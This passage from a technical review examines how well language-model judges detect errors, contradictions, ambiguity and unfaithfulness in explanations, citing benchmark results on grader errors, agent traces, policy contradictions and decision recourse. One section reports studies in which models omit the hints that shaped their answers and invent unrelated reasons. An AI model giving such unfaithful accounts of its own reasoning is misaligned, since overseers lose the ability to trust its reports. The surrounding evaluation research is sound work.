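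The grader errors came mainly from rule-based programs. One gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18. A language model would probably have recognised that the two are equal, but it can't easily compensate for a flawed reference answer. On a benchmark in condensed matter physics, the experts repaired 29 of 50 questions and dropped one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score then rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same language-model judge.

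This doesn't mean that most references are wrong. On four of the benchmarks, the physicists only looked at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt, and such questions tend to have more faulty references. The audit also gives little evidence about how often a faulty reference leads a judge to accept a wrong answer. But when a strong explainer and a reference disagree, the reference may well be wrong, and a judge that always trusts it will flag correct explanations as errors.

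### Flagging a text and finding the error

A judge can reject a flawed explanation for the wrong reason. Suppose it rejects the loan letter because it flags the true sentence about late payments, and it misses the false 52% figure. The rejection counts as a detection, but anyone who acts on that reason will change a true sentence and leave the false one in place.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, measured the two abilities separately. The judge first had to say whether a solution was correct or flawed, and for flawed solutions it also had to identify the error. A Claude model then compared its description with an expert's. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. These are the best scores for several kinds of material:

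| Material | Correct or flawed (F1) | Identified the expert's error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical exam answers | 0.94 | 80% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69% |
| Problems applying theorems | 0.87 | 87% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.97 | 77% |
| Arguments with the right verdict but faulty reasons | – | 40% |

The columns use different measures, so the gap within a row is not simply a drop in accuracy. F1 here treats correct solutions as the positive case. Half of the science questions had flawed solutions, so a judge that approved everything would get an F1 of 0.67 on them. Comparing models is more informative. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but clearly worse at identifying the error.

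In the longer 2025 version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues report that GPT-4 drafted the flawed science solutions and that experts, most with PhDs, rewrote the majority so that the errors would fool a non-expert with internet access. To see how much of the difficulty came from not knowing the right answer, the researchers gave o3 the correct and flawed solutions side by side, labelled as such. It then agreed with the experts on the first error 79% of the time, compared with 69% for the best judge that saw only one solution. The confidence intervals overlap, but this suggests that seeing a correct solution helps with finding the error too. The result also suggests that no judge could score 100%, since people could disagree about which error comes first.

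The bottom row of the table is the most worrying for explanations. It covers texts that argue that a program works, or that it doesn't, and reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Such flaws aren't rare. In the dataset these texts came from, annotators had found problems in 323 of 648 arguments for the right verdict. The best judge identified the annotators' complaint in only 40% of cases. A human programmer managed 26%, so some of the judge's misses probably reflect disagreement about what counts as the problem. Still, Recchia and colleagues conclude that models find flaws more easily when an argument also ends in a wrong answer. A judge that knows a loan was refused doesn't get that help when it reads an explanation of the refusal, because the explanation ends in the correct outcome.

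*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models locate errors in solutions to recent, open-ended mathematics problems, where people had labelled the individual steps. It tested 29 verifiers, and with a few exceptions the open models performed worse than the closed ones.

Locating an error gets harder as texts get longer. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, using records of AI agents, which are models that work through a task over many steps. Each step includes the agent's stated thinking, its action and the result. Human annotators had marked the first mistake in each failed run, and six judges had to find it.

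The best judge picked the exact step in 26.8% of failed runs on software engineering tasks, which averaged 28 steps. The best result was 32.3% on computer-use tasks (33 steps) and 63.2% on science tasks (about 10 steps; 24 of 38 runs). A random guess among 28 steps would be right less than 4% of the time, so the judges had some ability. GPT-5.5 was exactly right in 22% of the failed software runs and within three steps in 49%. The human annotators didn't always agree on the step either, with a kappa of 0.73.

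Rahman and colleagues report that noticing a failure is much easier than locating it, but the best scores for noticing were only slightly better than a judge would get by flagging every run. On the computer-use tasks, the best F1 was 88%, while flagging every run would give 86% because three-quarters of the runs had failed. On the software tasks, flagging every run would give 68%, and only GPT-5.5 beat that, with 70%.

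Detection and false alarm rates make this easier to see. The false alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision (the share of flagged runs that had failed) and the numbers of failed and successful software runs.

| Judge | Detection rate | False alarm rate | First mistake located exactly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 55% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 48% | 27% |
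| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 34% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 17% | 7% |

The judges differ mostly in how readily they flag a run. GPT-5.5 catches far more failures than Claude Opus 4.6 but rejects three times as many successful runs. A pass from GPT-5.5 is much weaker evidence than a pass from the judges of olympiad proofs, because it reduces the odds of a failure only to about 40% of what they were.

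Model size doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on about 1,900 labelled runs, and report that it located the first mistake in a run better than the frontier judges did. They also used Scout to choose among several attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of computer-use tasks, Scout's choices succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices from the same pool.

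### Checking one claim at a time

If judges lose track of errors in long texts, one remedy is to give them less to check at once. *FActScore* (Min and colleagues, 2023) popularized a version of this. A model splits a text into single factual claims, and a judge compares each claim with a trusted source. The score is the share of claims that the source supports.

The first sentence of the loan letter contains at least two claims. One is the 52% figure, which the application form contradicts, and the other is the main reason for the refusal, which the form can neither confirm nor contradict. A judge that gives one verdict on the whole sentence might accept the figure because the reason sounds sensible. Giving each claim its own verdict makes this less likely and shows where the error is.

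Checking claims one at a time can produce many false alarms. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of sound claims and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one claim in about a third of texts with 20 sound claims. A claim can also lose its meaning when separated from the text around it. The method doesn't detect omissions, such as the second reason for refusal that the housing explanation left out, or contradictions between two claims when the source covers neither. The next section discusses planted contradictions.

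Recchia and colleagues ran a similar test on sentences instead of claims. Experts reviewed every sentence of arguments that older GPT models had written about surgery, law and Lojban, an artificial language with strict grammar. The best model judges reached an F1 of 0.94 on surgery, which matched the majority vote of three clinicians, and 0.90 on law and Lojban. When a sentence was flawed, the best judges identified the expert's complaint 82% to 87% of the time.

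Some of the remaining error is in the labels. Recchia and colleagues left out the many sentences on which the experts disagreed. When at least one of the two reviewers objected to a surgery sentence, the other saw no problem with it 44% of the time. The scores therefore apply to the clearer cases, but a model used in practice will also be given sentences on which experts disagree.

Claims about numbers should be easier to check, as long as the judge has the data. In *TSQueryBench*, Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues (2026) gave six models a series of 100 to 500 numbers, a question about it and an explanation, which the models had to classify as correct, partly correct or incorrect. In one case the series jumps from 16.17 to 89.20. The correct explanation gives the rise as 451.5%, a partly correct one gives it as 470.4%, and an incorrect one states that nothing unusual happened. A program generated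 1,500 such explanations from templates.

Qwen3-8B got 72% right, Gemma 4 31B 67%, DeepSeek v3.2 56% and Gemma 3 12B 47%. Claude 3 Haiku got 35%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, and Llama 3.1 8B got 29%, below that level. Sivalingam and colleagues describe the models as reliable at this, which seems generous. But these are mostly small or old models, and their scores are weak evidence of how a current frontier model would do.

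The study's main argument is that models judge such explanations better than they write them. When the same models wrote their own explanations, only 13% to 38% were correct. This comparison somewhat favors judging, because a model choosing among three labels can get about a third right by guessing. The best evidence comes from questions about changes in volatility. The models wrote almost no correct explanations for these, yet Qwen3-8B classified 72% of the ready-made ones correctly.

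The design may have made judging easier than in practice. The correct explanations follow fixed templates, while the program made the incorrect ones wordy and hedged, so a judge could classify some correctly from the style alone. The design may also have made the partly correct class unreasonably hard to judge. The program changed each number by a random amount of up to 15% in either direction, so about one change in 15 was smaller than 1%.

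A few lines of code would calculate the 451.5% exactly. If a judge can run code, it seems better to have it compute the figures than read them off a list of 500 numbers. For claims about the outside world, the equivalent tool is a search engine. "Setting and comparing confidence thresholds" covers judges that search the web only when unsure.

### When there is nothing to look up

Some explanations, such as why one research plan is more promising than another, can't be checked against records or by calculation. Experienced people can still judge these better than chance, but there is no answer key apart from their opinions.

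*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement by having models choose between two AI safety research proposals and comparing their choices with experts' labels on 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would match 50% of the time, and the margin of error with 92 pairs is about ten points either way, so the best model may have done little better than chance.

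Newer models have not obviously improved on this task. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, 2026) reports a rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. With so few pairs, a score somewhat below chance could easily be bad luck. But GPT-6.2 Astra is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the low scores can't be explained by the use of older models as judges.

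## Contradictions, incoherence and ambiguity

A judge can find a contradiction from the text alone, but to find an ambiguity it has to compare two readings of the same sentence. To find a gap in the reasoning, it has to check for missing steps, since every sentence may be true even when the reasoning is incomplete.

### Comparing claims in pairs

Two statements can differ without contradicting each other. *CLASH* (As Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a study of contradictions in workplace policies, counts two rules as contradictory only if some situation falls under both and no course of action satisfies both. A leave policy for professors doesn't conflict with a stricter one for temporary staff, because nobody belongs to both groups.

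The direct way to find contradictions is to split a text into claims and ask the judge about every pair. A text with n claims has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 claims give 190 pairs and 100 claims give 4,950. One of the policy collections in *CLASH* had 1,755 clauses, or about 1.5 million pairs.

Checking every pair of claims in a 20-claim explanation takes 190 calls. That may be practical, but false alarms accumulate even faster than they do when the judge checks single claims. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of consistent pairs and its mistakes are independent, it will flag something in 85% of sound texts with 20 claims.

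Comparing claims in pairs also misses contradictions that only arise among three claims. Suppose an explanation includes the claims that the lender refuses only people whose debt payments exceed half their income, that it refused this applicant, and that this applicant's payments are 45% of income. Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. Twenty claims form 1,140 triples, so checking every triple soon becomes impractical.

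The alternative is to give the judge the whole text and ask for all the contradictions in it. This takes one call, and the judge can in principle find contradictions that involve any number of claims, but it may also report many that aren't real. In tests by As Sami and colleagues, Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick found over 90% of the contradictions planted within single documents, but raised seven or eight false alarms for each one they found.

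*CLASH* is a compromise between the two methods. A program first selects pairs of clauses on related subjects, about 31,000 of the 1.5 million. To help it find conflicts between clauses that use different words, a language model writes an imaginary contradiction of each clause, and the program looks for real clauses that resemble it. A small model then narrows these pairs to 490, and a stronger model judges each remaining pair after being shown the five clauses on either side of both clauses.

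When GPT-5.1 was given only the two clauses being compared, it found 81 of the 100 contradictions planted in a local government's policies and raised 29 false alarms. When it was also given the surrounding text, it found 76 and raised only 5 false alarms. Policies often state a rule in one clause and its exception in the next, so a rule read alone can seem to contradict something the exception allows. Claims taken singly from an explanation can mislead in the same way. "The applicant has no debts" and "the applicant owes $9,000" are compatible if they refer to different dates, and the dates may be in a neighbouring sentence.

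Contradictions between documents were harder to find than those within a single document. In the local government's policies, the stronger models found 82% to 94% of the contradictions within a document but only 55% to 59% of those between documents. *LegalWiz* (2025) reports a similar difficulty with legal texts. A language model working alone found 88% of the contradictions between documents, but only 32% of those it reported were real, compared with 74% of those it reported within a document.

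As Sami and colleagues also found five contradictions that nobody had planted. For example, two policies at one university require different forms for the same discrimination report. Nobody knows how many more contradictions the policies contain, so a detection rate can't be calculated from these five.

### Planted contradictions in research papers

Research papers are more like long explanations than policies are, because they argue for conclusions. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers from AI conferences, one in each altered copy. A language model first mapped how the statements in a paper support its main claims. Another model then rewrote a paragraph to contradict either a main claim or a statement that supports one directly or through other statements, down to details of the experiments.

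AI reviewing systems then wrote ordinary reviews of the altered papers, without instructions to look for contradictions. OpenAI's o3 compared each review with the original and altered paragraphs and decided whether the review had caught the contradiction. The table gives the share of contradictions caught.

| System | Main claims | One step away | Two steps away | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
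| Multi-Layered Review, four reviews | 73% | 47% | 32% | 41% |
| Multi-Layered Review, one review | 61% | 32% | 20% | 28% |
| LLM-Review with Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23% | 8% | 16% |
| LLM-Review with GPT-4.1 | 15% | 8% | 4% | 6% |

In Teo and colleagues' own system, Multi-Layered Review, Claude Sonnet 4 (a 2025 model) outlines the paper, reads it critically, and then writes the review. The score of LLM-Review, an older and simpler system, more than doubled when Claude replaced GPT-4.1. Teo and colleagues attribute the increase to the choice of model, but the original version also cut papers off after 6,500 tokens (roughly 5,000 words), while the Claude version had no limit.

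The four reviews together caught 73% of the contradicted main claims. If their misses had been independent, they would have caught about 98%, so they must often have missed the same claims.

In a check on 50 reviews that had caught the contradiction, o3 recognised this only 87% of the time, so the best system's true rate is probably closer to 47% than 41%. But reviews that list many weaknesses can score too well, because they have more chances to include the right one and the benchmark doesn't penalise false alarms.

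Some of the contradictions may also have been impossible to find. In one paper, the rewriting model changed the settings of an experiment, such as doubling a limit from 4/255 to 8/255. Unless the paper gives the original settings somewhere else, the altered copy doesn't contradict itself. Teo and colleagues take the lower scores for minor statements as support for their severity scale, but altered copies that contain no contradiction could explain part of the drop.

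The same system did worse on real mistakes. The test used 211 papers, mostly in mathematics and physics, that their authors had withdrawn with a comment on what was wrong. The system's reviews raised exactly the problem the authors had described in 16% of cases and a similar one in 26%. Teo and colleagues suggest that planted contradictions are easier to spot because they disturb the text. In a sample of 50 planted contradictions, human raters thought that 34% didn't flow naturally from the surrounding sentences. Teo and colleagues also point out that the system was built for machine learning papers, and that it did worse on longer papers. It found a similar problem in 32% of papers of up to 10 pages but in only 14% of those with 21 to 30.

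The kind of error differed too. One author withdrew a paper because of a flaw in a lemma, which a reviewer can find only by following the proof. The lower scores therefore don't measure how well the system would find accidental contradictions.

### Reasoning that reads well but doesn't follow

Developers often ask judges to rate a text's coherence, typically from 1 to 5. This rating mostly measures how well the sentences fit together, not whether the reasoning is sound. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, tested judges by damaging texts in specific ways. To damage coherence, they rearranged the sentences or inserted the wrong connecting words, such as "however" where there was no contrast. Neither change tests whether a conclusion follows from the reasons for it.

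This explanation of a refusal would probably get a high coherence rating:

> People with long credit histories usually repay their loans. This applicant opened a first credit account only eight months ago. The applicant is therefore unlikely to repay.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even though the sentences are clear, in a sensible order and about the same subject. Suppose 95% of people with long credit histories repay their loans, and so do 93% of people with short ones. Then the first two sentences could both be true and the applicant would still be very likely to repay. The missing premise is that people with short histories usually don't repay. A judge that already associates short histories with risk might supply this premise without reporting it, much as the judges of olympiad proofs filled in missing steps.

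A developer could skip the coherence rating and have the judge write down what else must be true for the conclusion to follow, then check whether the text or the record supports it. The judge could also try to describe a case in which all the reasons are true and the conclusion is false, like the one with 95% and 93%. Either check will produce false alarms if the judge applies it too strictly, since nearly every explanation leaves something unstated and hidden premises are a frequent reason for rejection ("Setting and comparing confidence thresholds"). A missing premise is a problem only if the reader would not accept it.

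Coherence ratings from language models also reflect other qualities of the text. Hu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and its four sets of scores mostly correlated with one another much more strongly than the experts' did. Its scores for one quality sometimes matched the experts' scores for a different quality better than their scores for the same one. When a prompt asked only about fluency, which concerns individual sentences, the model's written analysis still discussed other qualities.

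Chehbouni and colleagues describe this as a problem of *discriminant validity*, meaning that a score intended to measure one quality may partly measure another. They also found that researchers define the qualities inconsistently. Three papers validated judges against the same set of expert ratings, but one prompt included the experts' definition of fluency, another had a new definition, and the third had none. A judge's agreement with the experts is hard to interpret if the judge and the experts were rating different qualities.

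GPT-3.5 is very old, but newer judges show a similar tendency. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had 12 judges score several traits of the same essays, then measured how strongly the trait scores correlated after controlling for each essay's overall quality. The average correlation was 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. For trained human raters, it was between 0 and 0.07 in one group but reached 0.26 in another, so some people separate the traits no better than the average model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has judges assess one criterion per call to reduce this effect. That seems sensible, although the GPT-3.5 example shows that it won't always work.

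Even when a judge rates the right quality, it may use the rating scale differently from an expert. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 with experts on 1,600 summaries. On coherence, the models agreed moderately with the experts, scoring 0.52 and 0.56 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On fluency, agreement was below chance. The experts' typical rating was the top mark for 86% of the summaries. The models were much stricter, though they ranked the summaries in a somewhat similar order. A fixed rule such as "reject anything below 4" could therefore give very different results with a model than with an expert.

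### Whether models notice a second reading

There is less evidence on ambiguity, and most of it comes from tasks other than judging explanations. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) tested how well GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet could identify three ambiguities planted in each of several business tasks. All four models had F1 scores above 0.93 for imprecise definitions and inconsistent information, but results for the other types of ambiguity varied a lot between models.

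This was easier than screening real explanations. The prompt described the possible types and required exactly three answers, so the models didn't have to decide whether there was any ambiguity. The high scores show that models can recognise some ambiguities when someone tells them to look, as Naik and colleagues also found with errors in proofs.

*Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) tested ways to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. Making small changes to a question without rephrasing its meaning worked better than paraphrasing it or sampling several answers to see whether they differed. A likely reason is that a model can choose the same reading every time it answers, and a paraphrase can remove the second reading. If so, ten identical verdicts from a judge are little evidence that an explanation is clear.

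A judge may also miss a second reading because it interprets the text charitably, as people often do. If Cassie hates coffee but buys it every day, we might assume that she buys it for her coworkers. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2026) takes this example from ordinary conversation and tests whether models can invent such explanations. Thirteen models wrote explanations to reconcile pairs of statements that a judge, Gemma-4-31B, had labelled contradictory. The judge then read each pair again with the explanation added. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded with about 62% of the pairs.

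Those models were following an instruction, but a judge may do something similar without one. In *CLASH*, GPT-5.1 was asked to judge most of the planted contradictions that it missed. It usually dismissed them because it decided that the two clauses governed different situations, which is true of some pairs of rules but was not true of these.

If a sentence is ambiguous, a charitable judge might check only the reading that fits the rest of the letter, find it true and pass the sentence. Knowledge of lending can make this worse, because it helps the judge find the sensible reading easily, while the applicant may find only the other one.

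### Asking for two incompatible restatements

One way to counter this is to ask the judge to restate a sentence in two ways that can't both be true, but that a careful reader might each accept as its meaning. If the judge can't do this, it should answer "one reading".

Suppose a refusal letter includes the sentence "All of the applicant's accounts were not in good standing." The judge might offer these restatements:

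- None of the applicant's accounts was in good standing.
- At least one of the accounts was in good standing, and at least one was not.

The two readings can't both be true, and the difference matters to the applicant, who has to fix either every account or only some of them. An ordinary accuracy check could easily miss this ambiguity. If the record shows one account in arrears and two in order, a charitable judge will take the sentence to mean only some accounts and mark it as true.

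Requiring the restatements to be incompatible stops the judge from offering the same reading in different words. For instance, "The applicant has large debts" and "the applicant owes a lot of money" would fail this requirement. A separate model call can check this by comparing only one pair.

The judge then needs to reread the surrounding text. If the next sentence is "The credit card was in arrears, but the car loan was up to date," only the second reading is possible, so there is no flaw to report. The judge should also check whether the reader would act differently under the two readings, since many ambiguities are harmless.

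The main risk is that the test will flag clear sentences as ambiguous, because a model that has to produce two readings will sometimes invent a far-fetched one. Given "The applicant missed payments in March and April", it might suggest that the two months were in different years. The test is only a proposal, so anyone who uses it should first measure its error rates on both ambiguous and clear sentences.

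### When careful readers disagree

People can read a text carefully and still disagree about whether it contains a flaw. Chan and colleagues used pairs of statements from a dataset in which 100 people had labelled each pair. "Contradiction" was the most common label for 275 of the pairs, but an average of only 62 people chose it for these pairs, and it was never unanimous. Gemma-4-31B called 195 of the 275 contradictory. The other 80 aren't all clear mistakes, especially as the model agreed with the majority on 94% of the pairs where at least 80 people had chosen the same label.

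When human raters disagree, a common practice is to combine their labels into one "correct" answer and ignore the disagreement. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues against treating disagreement between experts as mere noise, because it may reflect real differences in interpretation. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that comparing a language model judge with the combined label in these cases often makes the judge seem to match or surpass people. It would be better to report a judge's results separately for texts on which people agree and texts on which they don't.

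A related problem arises when one rater finds two labels defensible but has to choose one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this forced choice with a *response set*, in which raters mark every label they consider reasonable.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that the share of raters who find a label defensible can't be determined from forced choices unless the instructions specify what to do when more than one label fits. Suppose 40% of raters call an explanation flawed and 60% call it sound. The share who find "flawed" defensible could be anything from 40% to 100%. If 30% of the people who chose "sound" would also have accepted "flawed", the share is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.30, or 58%. A company that holds back any explanation that at least half its raters could reasonably call flawed should then hold this one back, but the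 forced choices alone would suggest passing it.

Judges also differ in how they resolve such cases. When judges said that a summary wasn't fluent, the chance that they would also have accepted "fluent" ranged from 10% to 53% across models. Two judges can therefore consider the same labels reasonable but give different verdicts, and one may score higher in a validation study because it happens to choose between those labels as the human raters do.

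Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters with 11 rating tasks and nine models. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. That figure partly depends on assumptions, because the researchers had no response sets from people. They constructed the sets from the forced choices, using the range of tie-breaking behavior they had measured in the models.

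Their first recommendation is to add a clearly defined option for cases where more than one label fits. If that isn't possible, raters should mark every defensible label. When forced-choice labels already exist, collecting both kinds of rating for a small subset can recover much of the lost information. In their experiments, a subset of 100 items was enough to do almost as well as complete response sets. For the letter about the applicant's accounts, the extra option could be "depends on the reading", and raters could be told to treat the ambiguity as a flaw whenever the wrong reading would lead the applicant to do the wrong thing.

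## Judging explanations of how a model works

An unfaithful explanation of a model is harder to catch than a contradiction or an ambiguity, which a careful judge can find in the text itself. The explanation can be clear, consistent and right about every fact of the case but still give the wrong cause of the model's behavior.

### Two lenders, one letter

Suppose an applicant spends 60% of their income on debt payments and lives in a postcode where many people have defaulted. Two lenders refuse the application. Lender A's model refused because of the debts, while lender B's model ignores debts and refused because of the postcode. Both lenders send the same letter: "We refused this application because debt payments take up 60% of your income."

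The letter is faithful for lender A and unfaithful for lender B. A judge that sees only the letter can't tell which is which:

1. The judge's verdict depends on the text in its prompt, plus some randomness.
2. The two texts are identical, so the judge is equally likely to flag either one.
3. Across pairs like this, its detection rate therefore equals its false alarm rate.
4. When the two rates are equal, a pass leaves the odds of a flaw unchanged.

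This is true of any judge, however capable, and of any prompt or voting rule. Adding the application form doesn't help, because both lenders received the same form.

The judge needs evidence that differs between the lenders. For example, somebody could resubmit the application with debt payments of 20%. Lender A's model would probably approve it, and lender B's would still refuse. Evidence about behaviour is also limited, because two models can give the same output for every input but compute it differently. The applicant may not care about that difference, but the judge has to check an explanation of what happens inside a model against the model's *activations*, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes a text.

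*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* tested whether three open models would acknowledge hints inserted into their private reasoning. Without a hint, over 99% of the models' lists included the expected item, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. With a hint that rejected the item out of hatred for humans, only 8% to 26% did, so the hint clearly caused most of the omissions. The models acknowledged this hint in only 1% to 18% of cases. They acknowledged milder hints, such as one about pseudoscientific groups co-opting Einstein's name, in 14% to 71% of cases.

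The models often made up unrelated reasons, such as wanting to include a range of scientific fields. A model could leave Einstein out for that reason, so a judge that sees only the list and the explanation has no grounds to reject the explanation.

### What the text can give away

Some of the made-up reasons were less plausible. One was that the list favoured scientists "whose contributions occurred primarily in the 20th century". Einstein published nearly all of his major work after 1900, so this rule would have kept him on the list, and a judge with some general knowledge can reject the explanation. A judge can also reject an explanation in which a model without internet access claims to have looked something up. Text alone can therefore sometimes show that an explanation is wrong, but an explanation that passes these checks could still be false, like lender B's letter.

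Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) present a more serious challenge to the argument. In *Would this change your answer?*, they tested how well a model can guess the causes of behaviour from a transcript. To find cases with known causes, they collected 30 responses to each prompt, then had Claude Opus 4.6 look for unexpected behaviour and edit the prompt to find out what changed the behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When Claude renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. This is strong evidence that the parameter names caused the error.

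The researchers then gave other models the transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour substantially. The edit had substantially changed the behaviour in half or slightly more of the 1,294 cases. From the transcript alone, GPT-5.5 reached an AUROC of 0.82, Opus 4.8 0.81 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.79.

These scores are far above chance, so a judge can learn something about a model from text. Language models share many tendencies, and a predictor can often use them to guess the cause. The argument about the two lenders still holds, since it only concerns explanations that look the same whichever cause is real.

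The guesses aren't good enough to replace the experiment. Opus 4.8 correctly classified about 73% of the edits that mattered and 74% of those that didn't. If half of the proposed causes are real, a cause the model accepts is real about 74% of the time. The test also left out behaviours without a clear cause, which are probably harder to predict. A complete investigation with edited prompts costs only $1 to $2 in model calls, so it makes sense to run one for an important explanation.

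### Explaining a decision made by fixed rules

When a decision follows written rules, a program can work out exactly which facts caused it. Arunkumar V used this in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* to grade both explanations and judges. The housing case, in which a family had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, comes from that paper.

A set of facts is *sufficient* if it guarantees the refusal whatever the other facts are. A *reason* is a sufficient set that is no longer sufficient if any fact is removed. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes how to find every reason in a system with ten facts. For each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets of facts, a program holds the subset's facts fixed, tries every combination of the others and checks whether the decision ever changes. A second method, based on logic, found the same reasons in all 124,416 possible cases.

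An explanation offers *recourse* if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision without changing what the person is asking for. Arunkumar V shows that this happens exactly when the explanation cites at least one changeable fact from every reason. If it cites none from some reason, that reason will still guarantee a refusal however the person changes the cited facts. If no change to the cited facts helps, the facts left unchanged must be enough to guarantee a refusal, so they contain a reason from which the explanation cites no changeable fact. In the housing case, the assets are one reason and the home is another, but the explanation cites only the assets, so it offers no recourse.

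The study covered seven rule systems. Four control access to software, and three decide eligibility for US food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six systems, when a refusal had several reasons, citing just one was useless in 95% to 100% of cases. In the seventh, the reasons all shared a fact, so changing that fact could remove them all.

Twenty language models wrote 141,750 explanations of these decisions. Another model extracted the facts each explanation cited. On a sample of 200, its extractions led to the same verdict as a person's labels 95% of the time. For refusals with several reasons, the frontier models offered recourse in 92% to 99% of explanations, the larger open models in 44% to 97%, and the smaller ones in 23% to 70%.

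For the smaller models, naming a true reason predicted recourse very well when there was only one reason (AUROC 0.93) and not at all when there were several (0.49). The judges' ratings show the same problem:

| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for correct reasons | AUROC: correct reasons | AUROC: would acting on it work | AUROC: overall quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
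| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

These AUROCs measure how well the ratings separate explanations that offer recourse from those that don't. The correctness ratings have low AUROCs mostly because a reason can be correct without being enough to offer recourse, which isn't the judges' fault. But the correctness ratings also barely tracked whether the explanation named a real reason (0.54 to 0.56), so the judges failed to answer the question they were asked.

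Asking about an explanation's quality worked surprisingly well, partly because the question came right after one about whether acting on the explanation would work. When GPT-6 Luna received each question in a separate call, its AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.89 on the quality question and stayed about the same on the question about acting on the explanation.

The explanation about assets is faithful in the sense that the rule really did bar the family, so a faithful explanation can still be bad advice. The study also shows that a strong judge can work out the consequences of a change when its prompt contains the complete decision procedure. It can't show that a judge could do this for a neural network, because nobody can write out a large network as a page of readable rules. Even explaining the decisions was much harder without the rules. When Gemma-4-31B didn't have them, the share of its explanations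 that offered recourse fell from 97% to 58%, and from 100% to 15% for public housing.

The study also does not test whether a model can explain its own computation. Gemma explained the housing rules, and nobody checked those explanations against Gemma's computation.

Recourse is also a generous standard, since it only requires that some change to the cited facts would work. Arunkumar V asked three of the smaller models to tell people exactly what to change. 25% to 34% of their explanations offered recourse, but following the advice as written succeeded only 17% to 21% of the time. Simply asking for every rule that caused the refusal raised the share of explanations with recourse by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that had been below 90%.

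### Exact answers from model checking

A program that acts over many steps, such as one that steers a robot, is harder to check than a single refusal. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) get exact answers from a model checker, a tool that goes through every possible state of a system and computes the probability of each outcome.

In a slippery grid, for example, a move to the right might reach the intended square 80% of the time and slide sideways otherwise. For every square, the checker computes the highest achievable chance of reaching the exit, and the chance after each possible first move. If the chance from one square is 0.9 after moving right and 0.6 after moving down, an explanation that gives down as the best move there is false, and the checker can establish this without a judge.

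Gross and Spieker used seven such environments to test whether language models correctly identify the facts an explanation would rely on. The models had to answer questions such as which move is best, which of two states is safer, or whether every successful route passes through a given state. Qwen3.5 passed 85% of the tests, Gemma 4 31B 70% and Gemma 3 1B 43%, while random answers passed 51%. Results varied widely between environments, with Qwen3.5 passing 99% of the tests on a river-crossing puzzle but 59% on job scheduling.

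A model that fails these questions can't be relied on to explain any program in the same environment. Passing them is weaker evidence of reliability, because the questions are about the best possible behaviour, and a particular program may have moved right for another reason. Gross and Spieker also acknowledge that the test can't show whether an explainer's wording is faithful to its own computation.

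### Predicting when a neuron is active

A neural network has no rule book, but researchers can still test an explanation of one of its parts by using it to make predictions. In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI did this for the neurons of GPT-2, an early language model, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Their method is now called simulation scoring:

1. Find texts that make the neuron strongly active, and have a language model describe what they have in common.
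2. Give a second model, the simulator, only the description and some text, and have it predict how active the neuron will be on each token (a word or part of one).
3. Run the real network on the same text, and compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

Suppose a neuron's activity on the tokens "from", "Tokyo", "to" and "Paris" is 0, 8, 0 and 4. The simulator predicts 0, 10, 0 and 10 from the description "city names", and the correlation with the actual activity is 0.90. It predicts 0, 0, 0 and 10 from "European capitals", and the correlation drops to 0.17.

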